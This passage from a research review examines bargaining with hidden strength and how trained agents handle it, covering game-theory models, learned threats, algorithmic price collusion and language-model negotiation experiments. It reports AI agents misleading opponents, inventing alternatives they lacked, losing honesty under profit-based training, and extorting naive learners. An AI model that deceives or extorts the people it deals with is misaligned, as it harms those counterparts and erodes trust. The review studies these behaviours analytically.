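China hid the troops that would have made its warnings believable, which is puzzling if it wanted to deter the advance. Slantchev argues that China had conflicting incentives. Showing its strength might have prevented the advance, but if the Americans had advanced anyway, they would have been better prepared, and their aircraft might have destroyed the Chinese force before it could fight. Slantchev rejects other writers' explanations that Washington mistakenly dismissed a credible threat or that China wanted a war.

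In Slantchev's model, B makes a demand, and A doesn't know whether B is strong or weak. A can accept or fight, and can prepare at a cost before fighting. Suppose preparing costs A 0.06 and lowers B's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.6 if B is strong, and from 0.3 to 0.25 if B is weak. Preparing is then worthwhile for A only if q, the probability it assigns to B being strong, is above 0.2. If q starts at 0.25, one equilibrium is as follows.

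| B's demand | Who makes it | A's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Weak B always, strong B three times out of four | Fights unprepared with probability 0.20, otherwise accepts |
| 0.76 | Strong B one time out of four | Prepares and fights with probability 0.98, otherwise accepts |

A demand for 0.48 lowers A's estimate of q to exactly 0.2, so A has no reason to prepare. A strong B expects about 0.50 from either demand, but it would prefer A to reject the lower demand, because fighting an unprepared A is worth 0.6 to B. A therefore cannot treat a modest demand, or the absence of a costly signal, as proof that B is weak.

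Slantchev finds that strong B feigns weakness less often when preparation would help A more. In that case, A prepares even when it thinks B is probably weak, so B finds it harder to catch A by surprise.

The model has other equilibria, including one in which strong B always reveals itself, though Slantchev gives reasons to expect a deceptive one. He also assumes that a fight begins only if A rejects a demand. In the computing cluster, B can start jamming without first making a demand. A strong B that could catch A unprepared this way would expect 0.6, more than from either demand.

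### Removing one's own options

Commitment can also make a threat believable. Suppose A knows that B is weak and offers it 0.3, and B threatens to fight unless it gets 0.39. Unless B has committed itself, the threat is empty, because a fight is worth only 0.2 to B, less than the offer. Game theorists rule out such threats with a condition called *subgame perfection*, which requires every planned action to be worth carrying out when the time comes.

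Now suppose B deletes its ability to accept less than 0.39 and proves this to A before A makes its offer. If A concedes, it keeps 0.61, slightly more than the 0.6 it would expect from fighting weak B. B has gained by giving up an option. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, is the classic discussion of this tactic.

The commitment guarantees that B will fight if A refuses, but it does not improve B's chance of winning. If A knew B was weak and B committed to demanding 0.6, A would fight, because conceding would leave it with only 0.4. So when A knows B's strength, commitment can get B a better split within the bargaining range but not one outside it. When B's strength is hidden, weak B can get a split outside that range. If q is 0.6 and both types of B commit to demanding 0.6, A values a fight at only 0.36, so it concedes and keeps 0.4.

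The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda mentions other ways to make threats credible. An agent that meets the same opponents repeatedly can build a record of carrying out its threats. People often refuse unfair offers even when refusing costs them money, and AI agents may pick up similar habits in training. But AI agents lack some of the signals that evolved in people, such as visible anger. Another question in the agenda is whether agents that are becoming harder to interpret would make commitments early, while others can still check them.

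### Stubborn opponents

An agent may profit from a reputation for stubbornness even if it could back down. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two sides that each have some chance of being a stubborn type, which never demands or accepts less than a fixed share. Ordinary agents can imitate this type. If the two demands are incompatible, each side waits for the other to concede, although delay makes the prize worth less to both. An ordinary agent that reveals it is not stubborn soon has to accept the other side's demand.

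For example, suppose A and B each demand 0.6 of a prize that loses 5 percent of its value every hour. An agent that concedes gets 0.4, so it loses about 0.02 by waiting an hour to concede. If its opponent concedes first, it gets 0.6 instead, a gain of about 0.2. Waiting is therefore just worthwhile if the opponent has about a 10 percent chance of conceding each hour, and in equilibrium both agents concede at this rate.

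Suppose A thinks B is stubborn with probability 0.1, while B thinks A is stubborn with probability 0.01. At the equilibrium rate, every ordinary B would have conceded after about 23 hours, and every ordinary A after about 46. This cannot be an equilibrium, because after 23 hours A would know that B was stubborn, and an ordinary A would concede at once. An ordinary B would foresee this and stop conceding shortly before then.

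The two deadlines have to coincide, so A must concede immediately with probability 0.9. An ordinary B then expects a payoff of 0.58, and an ordinary A expects 0.4. A small difference in reputation has a large effect on the terms. If both agents were stubborn with probability 0.01, neither would concede immediately. Ordinary agents would expect 0.4 each, and delay would waste the remaining 0.2.

Abreu and Gul show that this outcome does not depend on the exact bargaining procedure, as long as both sides can make offers frequently. They also show that delay disappears as stubborn types become very rare. If agents have many possible demands to choose from, the more patient side then gets the larger share. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) tested the model in laboratory experiments and found that people imitated the stubborn types, broadly as the theory predicts.

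### Commitments that clash

Stubbornness and commitment are most dangerous when both sides bind themselves before seeing what the other has done. Suppose A and B know they are equally strong, and a fight is worth 0.4 to each. Each can either bind itself to demand 0.55 or stay flexible.

| | B commits to 0.55 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A commits to 0.55 | They fight: 0.40 each | A gets 0.55, B gets 0.45 |
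| A stays flexible | A gets 0.45, B gets 0.55 | 0.50 each |

This is a game of Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one agent commits and the other gives way, and a third in which each commits with probability 0.5. In the third, they fight a quarter of the time, even though neither is hiding its strength.

An agent could avoid a clash by waiting to see what the other does. But if B knows that A will wait, B can safely commit, and A gets only 0.45. So each agent would prefer to commit first.

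The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests a more careful commitment, in which each agent binds itself to fight only if the other rejects a particular split. Each agent expects 0.475 from the third equilibrium, so both would do better by committing to an even split. The agenda acknowledges that this approach is fragile. If A considers 0.52 a fair share for itself and B insists on 0.5, their commitments still clash.

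Commitments that can lapse produce delay instead of permanent conflict. In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), *Tough negotiations*, bargainers first commit to incompatible offers, then reach agreement when one commitment happens to expire. The terms are more equal if commitments expire more quickly. For more than two bargainers, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that an inefficient equilibrium always exists if everyone must agree, but every equilibrium is efficient if a majority can decide.

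### When strength is no longer hidden

If A and B could both verify B's strength before bargaining, that would remove some of these problems but not others. Powell draws a similar distinction in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, between conflicts caused by missing information and those caused by an inability to commit.

| Source of conflict or delay | What one side does not know | Does it survive if both know each other's strength? |
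|---|---|---|
| Signalling strength | The other's strength | No |
| Feigning weakness | The other's strength | No |
| Fighting to learn relative strength | The odds of winning | No |
| War of attrition | How much the other values the prize | Yes |
| Stubbornness | Whether the other will ever concede | Yes |
| Incompatible commitments | What the other has bound itself to do | Yes |

Agents that no longer need to fight for information may still fight if they have too few ways to divide the prize. Hall and colleagues also simulate animals that know their odds from the start. Suppose the resource is worth 1, one animal wins 70 percent of fights, and a fight costs each animal 0.1. The stronger animal expects 0.6 from fighting, more than the 0.5 it would get from sharing equally. The weaker one expects 0.2, more than the 0 it would get from giving up the resource. If both use the strategy that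 did best in the simulations, they fight in every round after the first.

The animals cannot agree on an unequal split, even though giving 0.7 to the stronger and 0.3 to the weaker would leave both better off than fighting. A larger penalty for losing can also end the fighting, but on worse terms for the weaker animal. When the penalty is 1.2, the weaker animal gives way and the stronger one takes everything.

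## Do agents trained by reinforcement learn to threaten?

Hall and colleagues wrote their animals' strategies by hand. An agent trained by reinforcement starts out acting more or less at random, and training makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. Such an agent can learn to threaten without having a concept of a threat, if it occasionally tries refusing or retaliating and the other side responds in a way that raises its reward.

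Suppose A and B bargain repeatedly while both are learning. In each encounter B is strong with probability q = 0.6, and A can offer either 0.25 or 0.6. Strong B always refuses 0.25. If weak B accepts it, A averages 0.42 from the low offer, slightly more than the 0.4 it keeps by offering 0.6, so A learns to offer 0.25. But if weak B refuses the low offer more than a third of the time, A averages less than 0.4 from it, and training moves A towards offering 0.6. Weak B loses 0.05 each time it refuses, because it gets only 0.2 from a fight. Once A has switched, weak B gets 0.35 more in every encounter than it would by accepting the low offer.

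Whether weak B learns to refuse depends on how its training assigns credit. If training credits a refusal only with its effects in the current encounter, refusing always looks like a loss of 0.05, and weak B learns to accept. If training also counts the effects on later encounters, refusing can look profitable, provided that A is still learning or A's policy reacts to past refusals. B never announces anything, so A can discover the threat only when B refuses.

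### Two early negotiators

The agents that Lewis and colleagues trained by reinforcement in 2017 reached fewer deals with people than agents trained by imitation did. Chang (2020) points out in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they also misrepresented their intentions. Neither result shows that they had learned to use refusal as a threat.

Chang's own experiment comes closer to a learned threat. One neural network made offers for dividing three goods, and another accepted or refused them. A deal lost 5 percent of its value with each round of delay, and each network got −1 if they had not agreed after 20 rounds. At first the accepting network took any offer that gave it something. After about 1,600 training epochs, it began to let the talks fail, and both networks' rewards fell to −1. The offering network then conceded more.

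Chang calls this a non-credible threat, because a breakdown also hurts the network that causes it. But the breakdowns may have started by accident. Against a scripted opponent that conceded a little every round, Chang's accepting network learned to wait for better offers and sometimes waited past the deadline. Something similar could have happened here, putting the same pressure on the offering network as a threat would. To distinguish a threat from an accident, one would have to check whether the accepting network refused poor offers more often than fair ones.

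### Extorting a learner

An agent can also learn to shape its opponent's training on purpose. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts naive learners with learning-aware agents. A naive learner treats each game separately, as if its opponent never changed. A learning-aware agent collects its reward over a long series of games in which the opponent keeps learning, so it benefits from influencing what the opponent learns.

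They test both kinds in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1.

Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents discovered extortion by themselves when they trained against naive learners, even if they started out always defecting. William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies in 2012. An agent using such a strategy might always defect after its opponent has defected, but cooperate five times out of seven after its opponent has cooperated. An opponent that always defects then gets 0, while one that always cooperates gets about 0.43 a round and the agent gets about 1.29. Because the opponent's payoff rises steadily with how often it cooperates, a naive learner drifts towards full cooperation, even though the agent gets three times as much.

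When two agents that had learned extortion this way then trained against each other, they ended up cooperating. Each agent's policy still rewarded the other for cooperating more, and neither agent settled into accepting extortion. Groups that included naive learners also reached cooperation, but groups made up only of learning-aware agents from the start stayed in mutual defection because no agent could watch another learn.

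In a version with neural networks, the agents had to work out from an opponent's behaviour which kind of learner it was. They cooperated with other learning-aware agents and extorted the naive ones, keeping them cooperative early in a series of games and exploiting them towards the end. In a second game, two players gathered apples that grew faster when someone cleaned a river, and either could freeze the other for a while. Learning-aware agents got naive opponents to do more of the cleaning and attack less. The naive opponents still earned more than they did against agents trained by other methods, so being extorted was better for them than open conflict.

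Extortion doesn't always give way to cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues also examined LOLA, a 2018 method in which each agent predicts its opponent's next learning steps. Agents that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, but those that looked many steps ahead tried to extort each other and both did badly, much like two bargainers who make incompatible commitments.

Agents can learn to retaliate without modelling each other's learning. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Bertrand and colleagues that, under some conditions, simple learners playing the prisoner's dilemma against themselves move towards a strategy called Pavlov. This strategy punishes defection and then returns to cooperation.

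In all these games the payoffs were the same for everyone or fixed in advance. If B's strength were hidden, a learning-aware A would face a harder problem, since B might refuse an offer either because it was strong or to train A to offer more.

### Does learned punishment deter?

Simulated markets offer the most detailed evidence on learned retaliation. Two sellers earn more if both keep their prices high, but either could earn even more by undercutting the other. If trained agents keep prices high, each may be deterring the other from undercutting, or neither may have learned that undercutting is profitable. Researchers can't tell which from the prices alone, because neither agent undercuts in either case.

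Calvano and colleagues introduced a test for learned threats in 2020. They trained pairs of sellers by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of each action's estimated value in each situation, and then forced one seller to cut its price for one period. The other seller cut its price too, and both prices later recovered. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts.

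Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs after switching off learning. On a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price), the pairs averaged 0.67. When one seller undercut, its rival cut its own price in response in 1,013 pairs. On average the undercutting seller gained 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 afterwards, and ended up worse off in 92 percent of pairs.

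But in 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price when the researchers forced the other seller to *raise* its price. The recovery afterwards is also weak evidence that the sellers learned to threaten. In 914 pairs, the two sellers' policies lead back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so prices would recover from any disturbance.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best plan against each seller's partner, taking the partner's reactions into account. That plan would have raised the seller's profit by 17.5 percent on average, and only 124 of the 2,048 sellers had nothing to gain. The sellers missed these plans because they experimented less and less as training went on. Five more pairs that trained until their policies were stable could still have gained 10.4 percent.

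The learned responses also failed when sellers from different training runs met, with the price measure falling from 0.67 to 0.13. The sellers were also poor at heeding a threat. When they faced a scripted opponent that would keep its prices high until it was undercut and then lower them permanently, 77 percent quickly undercut it.

Koulouris and Campajola reach the opposite conclusion about traders. In their market, two agents must each sell 100 units of an asset in ten steps, and selling quickly lowers the price for both. They trained ten pairs of neural networks with PPO, a common method that changes a policy in small increments. Every pair learned to hold back its early sales, which left both traders better off than in the competitive equilibrium.

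Koulouris and Campajola trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the average selling schedule to find a deviation worth testing. They then forced one of the original traders to make that agent's first trade and let it return to its own policy. Its rival reacted by selling more in steps 2 to 5, which lowered the price while the deviating trader still had units to sell. In all 10,000 comparisons, the deviating trader lost more from this reaction than it had gained from its first trade. On average, the rival earned about as much as it would have without reacting. Other schedules would have earned the rival more and hurt the deviating trader less, so its response was not the most profitable one.

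The 10,000 comparisons are weaker evidence than 10,000 independent ones would be, because they come from ten pairs that repeated almost identical episodes. The test also covers only a forced first trade. Koulouris and Campajola did not calculate the best complete plan against a rival that reacts, the calculation in which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found large gains.

Koulouris and Campajola add that trades like the tested one became more common during training until about episode 18,000, then rarer, as one would expect if punishment had deterred them. However, the traders experimented less and less until about episode 30,000, which could also explain the decline.

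### What the opponent teaches

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied markets mid-run, forced a deviation in one copy, and used the same random numbers in both. Q-learning sellers answered a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the original cut lost money. Q-learning traders did not react, and the deviation earned 23 percent of a normal period's profit.

Noise is one likely reason. In Tran and Yu's trading market, random orders from other traders made it hard to tell when a rival had deviated. With less noise, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable. Koulouris and Campajola's market had almost no noise.

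Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices against different opponents. Models trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup and ignored their rival's price. Models trained against tit-for-tat, which copies the model's last price, learned to keep prices high but not to retaliate, because tit-for-tat never cuts first. Models trained against an opponent that undercut them in about half of all periods learned to match its cuts.

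Tran and Yu then paired each model with a copy of itself. The models trained against tit-for-tat earned 1.50 times the competitive profit, and those trained against the cheater earned 1.49 times. A 10 percent price cut would have been profitable against the first group. Against the second, it was unprofitable in four of nine training runs, although cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable. Two pairs of agents can therefore behave almost identically in normal play even though only one pair would punish a deviation.

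None of these models learned to wage a price war, although a war would have stopped the cheater for ten periods and, if it came early enough, earned more than matching its cuts. Each model tried a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies to the cheater. When Tran and Yu replaced one reply in ten with a price war, the model learned to wage war in all four runs, but in three of them it did so mostly in situations like those in which it had practised. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to wage war in 49 of 50 runs, though with thirty times as much experience. Agents may therefore fail to learn a costly threat because they hardly ever try it, even if it would earn them more. These models were small, most with 0.6 billion parameters, so larger ones might find such threats more easily.

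| Agents | Deviation | Did it pay? | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning sellers | Undercutting for one period | No, in 92% of pairs | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso |
| Q-learning sellers | Best plan against the partner's fixed policy | Yes, by 17.5% on average | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso |
| Q-learning sellers | Undercutting for one period | No | Tran and Yu |
| Q-learning traders | Trading harder for one period | Yes | Tran and Yu |
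| Language models trained against tit-for-tat | 10% price cut | Yes | Tran and Yu |
| Language models trained against a cheater | 10% price cut | No, in 4 of 9 runs | Tran and Yu |
| PPO traders | First trade of a profitable plan | No, in all ten pairs | Koulouris and Campajola |

The two audits of Q-learning sellers agree on what happens after a single price cut, but disagree, mainly about what counts as deterrence. Tran and Yu count any response that makes the tested deviation unprofitable, whatever rule produces it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso apply a stricter test by asking whether any plan would be profitable. The stricter test matters because learned retaliation may restrain a fellow learner that tries one small change at a time, yet fail against an opponent that plans several moves ahead or trained with a different agent.

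Developers may be able to train retaliation away. Koulouris and Campajola describe a 2026 method by Sivachandran and Paleja that penalises agents for reacting to past moves and adds artificial experiences in which deviations go unpunished. Agents trained this way retaliated less and colluded less. In a dispute like A and B's, though, an agent that never retaliates would probably be easier to exploit.

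### Contests with private valuations

The sellers and traders in these audits had no hidden strength or resolve. In *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023) trained agents for a contest among four contestants, each of whom privately knows how much it values the prize, between 1 and 1.5. They first compete in pairs. The higher bidder in each pair advances to the final, but all four pay their bids. In the final, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total bids, and both finalists pay what they bid in that round.

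The agents trained by playing against copies of themselves and came very close to the known equilibrium. No other strategy would have gained them more than about 0.001. This equilibrium is wasteful. For example, two finalists who both value the prize at 1.2 spend 0.3 each, which together is half of its value.

Pieroth and colleagues then made two contestants stronger by letting their valuations go up to 2. This is a difference in resolve, since a higher valuation doesn't help a contestant win with the same bid. The first round paired each weak contestant with a strong one. The weak contestants learned to bid nothing at low valuations, but more than a strong contestant would at high ones. An opponent that usually gives up can therefore be the more aggressive one when it does fight.

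A first-round bid can also send a signal if the other finalist sees it. The learned bids again came close to equilibrium, but this is weak evidence that the agents had learned to signal, because signalling changes the first-round bid by only about 0.001 according to Pieroth and colleagues' formulas. That is less than the typical error in the learned bids.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines hidden strength or endowments with a choice between settling and fighting. Chang's networks could settle or let the talks fail, but neither was stronger than the other. Pieroth and colleagues' contestants had private information but could not divide the prize.

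Researchers could run the missing experiment using the contest between A and B. B would privately learn whether it was strong, A would offer it a share, and B would accept or fight. Both agents would be trained at several values of q, the probability that B is strong. If each agent met a new partner every time, A should learn to make the low offer when q is below 2/3 and the generous one when q is above it. At q = 0.6, fights in more than 60 percent of encounters would mean that some weak Bs were also refusing the offer.

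In a second version, the same two agents would meet repeatedly and remember past encounters, so B's refusals could influence A's later offers. B's strength would change at random between encounters, so A could not infer it from earlier refusals. If B refused offers well above 0.2 when it was weak, that would be evidence of a learned threat. Refusing 0.2 when it was strong would not be, because a strong B has good reason to refuse that offer even if it will never meet A again.

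After training, the researchers would stop all learning, force A to make such offers, and record how often weak B refused and whether A then offered more. They would repeat the test with an A from another training run and calculate A's best plan against B. They would also train a B that gets no credit for later encounters. If B refused only when trained with this credit, its refusals would be due to their effect on A.

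The researchers could instead study hidden endowments by giving each agent a private number of spare machines, which it could use for jamming or keep for its own work. Each agent would then have to decide how hard to fight as well as whether to settle. Either experiment would probably need dozens of trained pairs, because Tran and Yu's results varied so much from one training run to the next.

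## How do language-model agents bargain when information is private?

A language-model agent usually has not been trained for the particular game it plays. Researchers describe its role, payoffs and private facts in a prompt, then let it exchange offers and messages with another agent. The two may fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. If they do agree, one may get much less than its position justifies, or even end up worse off than with no deal. One may also mislead the other, whether or not doing so helps it. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that the terms were good for both agents or that the agents were honest.

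In most of the experiments below, the private information is a valuation, such as the lowest price a seller would accept, and none of them lets an agent attack. They are therefore closer to cases of hidden resolve than of hidden strength, which in theory should make agreement easier to reach.

### Supply contracts

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knows how much demand to expect. The prompts give the payoff formulas, the probability of each level of demand and the cost of delay, but don't tell the agents which contracts to offer or how to revise their beliefs after a refusal.

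The agents agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations and captured 95.4 percent of the largest possible joint gain, before discounting for delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. At the discount rates in the prompts, this delay wasted 21 to 34 percent of the possible gain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* treats that figure as a stress test, and a few extra rounds between two programs may cost their owners almost nothing.

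Agreeing too readily was a more serious fault. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-range models and zero for the most capable ones.

The division of the gain depended more on which company had built a model than on how capable it was. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, buyers got on average 40 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's most capable model was the weakest seller against other companies' models, keeping 27 percent. Capability helped a little among OpenAI's models. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 percent and a GPT-5-mini buyer 35.2 percent.

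Each prompt stated how much the agents would lose by waiting, and these figures mattered more than any of the factors above. They accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the division that the design could explain. An owner might therefore gain by describing its agent as more patient than the owner is. But both agents in the experiment knew the figures, whereas a real counterpart would have to decide whether to believe them. An owner in a hurry has the same reason to exaggerate its patience as weak B has to claim to be strong.

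### Misleading messages that did not pay

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had agents bargain over groceries and studied the agents' honesty as well as the terms they agreed on. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's lowest acceptable price was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's highest was between $2.10 and $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

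In some games both agents knew both price limits, in some only one agent did, and in others each knew only its own. Five models played 80 games under each condition and reached a deal in at least 97.5 percent of them. A price of $2.10 for the rice would have suited every possible buyer and seller, which makes the high rate of agreement less impressive. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem concerns cases in which no such price exists.

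Theory predicts that an agent that knows both sides' limits will get most of the gain when its opponent knows only its own. The opposite happened with all five models.

| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller knew both limits | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both limits | Honesty of the informed seller / buyer (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 1.09 / 1.02 |
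| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 1.04 / 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 1.20 / 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 1.13 / 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 1.25 / 1.23 |

The honesty scores come from GPT-5.2, which read each conversation with access to both agents' limits. A score of 0 means outright lying, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, and 2 means withholding information without lying. Informed agents mostly misled their opponents and seldom lied outright. In one game, a Claude seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. The informed agents' opponents were slightly too trusting, scoring between 2.25 and 2.69 on a similar scale, where 2 means evaluating claims critically. GPT-5.2 was also one of the negotiators, so small differences between models may not mean much.

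Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed agents gave way to their opponents' extreme opening offers. A habit of meeting halfway would produce the same pattern. Suppose the seller would accept $1.80 and the buyer would pay $2.40. A buyer that doesn't know the seller's limit might open at $1.20, the lowest it could be. An informed seller might open at $2.40, the most this buyer can pay. They would meet at $1.80, which gives the buyer the whole gain. If both knew the limits, they would open at $1.80 and $2.40, and if neither did, at $1.20 and $3.00. Either way, they would meet at $2.10 and split the gain equally. The models' divisions were less lopsided than in this example, and the experiment does not establish that they followed this rule. But an informed agent could have done better by conceding less.

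### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, using its share of the gain as the reward. Training only the buyer lowered the average price by about 45 percent of the available gain. Training only the seller raised it by 35 or 47 percent, depending on the training algorithm. In the second case, the average price was above the most the buyer should have paid, so the untrained buyer lost money.

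Honesty fell at the same time, by 0.35 points for the trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for the trained sellers, although deception was not part of the reward. But the drop in honesty doesn't mean that deception earned the extra profit. In an example that Miceli-Barone and colleagues reproduce, the model's messages were almost the same bland pleasantries before and after training. Only its prices changed, moving past the other side's limit.

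When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, it closed fewer deals than before. Untrained agents had almost always reached agreement, but training both sides to bargain harder produced some failures. The total gain fell by as much as 14 percent of the available gain, and most of what remained shifted towards the seller.

### Strong and weak alternatives

A negotiator with a good alternative should hold out for better terms. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller, neither of whom knew the other's valuation. In the basic version, people settled at a median price of $230,000. Four small OpenAI models settled between $225,000 and $228,500, and several sellers revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against instructions.

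The researchers then rewrote the prompts to make one side strong or weak by changing its alternatives and time pressure. A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer a lower price. The median prices below come from conversations in which the agents also had details of the house and its neighbours.

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
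|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 | $230,000 | $233,800 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $233,800 |

Only GPT-4.1-mini responded to its bargaining strength in the right direction, and only as a buyer. The o4-mini seller did better when it was weak. GPT-4.1-nano became more rigid in its concessions when it was strong, but this did not change the price, and the pattern reversed without the details of the house.

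An agent's alternative normally determines the worst price it should accept, but settlements stayed within the same $225,000 to $235,000 range in every version, so an agent could reasonably have relied on its price limit and disregarded the rest. This partly defends the models, but it would not explain why a strong o4-mini buyer paid the maximum. In 7 percent of the basic negotiations, o4-mini also invented alternatives it did not have, while people did so in 3 percent.

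These models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better. An agent with the same fault would represent strong B poorly, because it might accept 0.2 as readily as weak B would. That would prevent the fight but leave its owner 0.4 worse off.

### Finding the cause of a bad deal

An agent may get poor terms because it misjudges its opponent, because some uncertainty is unavoidable, or because it uses what it knows poorly. When two language models bargain, researchers cannot easily tell which cause is responsible, since neither model's strategy is known. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore had 13 models negotiate with a program they had written. The models could not see the program's price limit, urgency or stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The researchers could calculate what a perfect reasoner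 would believe after each offer and how it would reply.

The agent goes through the same negotiation three times, first with its own beliefs, then with the correct probabilities, and finally knowing the hidden facts.

The method would work for A too. Suppose q is 0.6 but A believes it is 0.8. A then offers 0.6 and keeps 0.4. With the correct q, A would make the low offer and expect 0.44. If A learned B's type each time, it could offer 0.2 to weak B and 0.6 to strong B, and would average 0.56. A thus loses 0.04 by misjudging q and another 0.12 by not knowing B's type, which even a perfect reasoner would lose. If A knew B's type and still averaged less than 0.56, it would be making poor offers.

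Zhang and colleagues found that the leading models closed nearly every deal that could benefit both sides. The models differed in how much of the gain they obtained, how well they used verbal cues, how accurate their beliefs were and how reliably they followed the rules. Some negotiations had no price that could suit both sides, to test whether an agent would walk away. But walking away was always worth zero to both sides, so the benchmark does not test whether agents exploit a good alternative to a deal.

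### When more information reduces the gains

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested whether revealing hidden information helps prevent failed deals. They used ten models, usually pairing copies of the same one, and kept the markets and rules the same while changing only what each agent knew about the others.

In the first game, two agents trade units of two resources. Their endowments are public, but the value each agent places on a unit of each resource is private. An agent given coarse information also learns which resource its opponent values more, and one given full information learns the opponent's exact values.

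In one market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents with neither coarse nor full information traded one unit for one and achieved half of the possible joint gain. With coarse information, they traded two for two and achieved all of it. With full information, one agent traded one unit for two of the other resource. That agent did better than it had with coarse information, but the joint gain fell to 75 percent of the maximum.

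Across 90 markets, moving from coarse to full information lowered GPT-6 Sol's joint gain from 97.7 to 90.8 percent of the maximum and GPT-5.1's from 97.2 to 88.4 percent. It raised GPT-6 Luna's from 68.9 to 79.0 percent and Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1 to 85.6 percent. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 had already found nearly the best trades with coarse information, so exact values mainly helped them compete over the gains. In markets that favoured such competition by the second agent, GPT-6 Sol made more than twice as many counteroffers with full information that benefited the agent making them but reduced the joint gain. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percent of the maximum, while the first agent's fell by 22.5 percent.

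The advantage of coarse information disappeared when good trades were harder to find. With ten resources instead of two, full information produced larger joint gains for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged.

A second game more closely resembles A's choice between a generous offer and a low one. A seller's cost and a buyer's valuation are each between 20 and 100. With coarse information, the agents know that some price would benefit both, but not which price. When GPT-5.1 agents could exchange four messages, they agreed in 70 percent of these negotiations, compared with 93.3 percent with full information. One would expect this difference if some negotiations failed because an agent unknowingly demanded more than the other could accept.

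Full information also made the division much less even. Erdogan and colleagues score a deal from 0 to 1 by multiplying the two agents' gains and scaling the product so that an equal split scores 1. A split of two-thirds to one-third scores 0.89, and a 95–5 split scores 0.19. GPT-5.1's average score for completed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. In the shortest version, where one agent makes an offer and the other replies, GPT-5.1 sellers with full information got 97.3 percent of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4 percent when they replied. Equilibrium theory predicts nearly the same result, just as it predicts that A would offer B only the minimum if it knew B's type.

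Longer talks led to fairer terms for several models. With full information, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. Grok 4.7's terms remained one-sided, and its sellers still got 98.7 percent with six messages when they went first, which also gave them the last offer.

The largest losses occurred in an auction among three buyers and three sellers, who each named one price without seeing the others'. With coarse information, they knew who valued the goods most and whose costs were lowest. Full information reduced the joint gain from 94.6 to 64.1 percent of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97.4 to 62.1 percent for Grok 4.7. For example, if a buyer and a seller both know that the buyer would pay 90 and the seller's cost is 40, the buyer may bid 45 and the seller may ask for 85, so they miss a trade with a joint gain of 50. Neither has deceived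 the other, and the trade fails because their demands conflict in the same way as incompatible commitments.

Who receives the information also matters. In the trading game, outcomes were close to the best possible when a mediator had the exact values and proposed a trade that the agents could accept or refuse. Agents bargaining directly in the same markets did better with coarse information. The researchers supplied the mediator with the values, so unlike Hörner and colleagues' mediator, it did not have to get honest reports from the agents.

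### Warm and dominant agents

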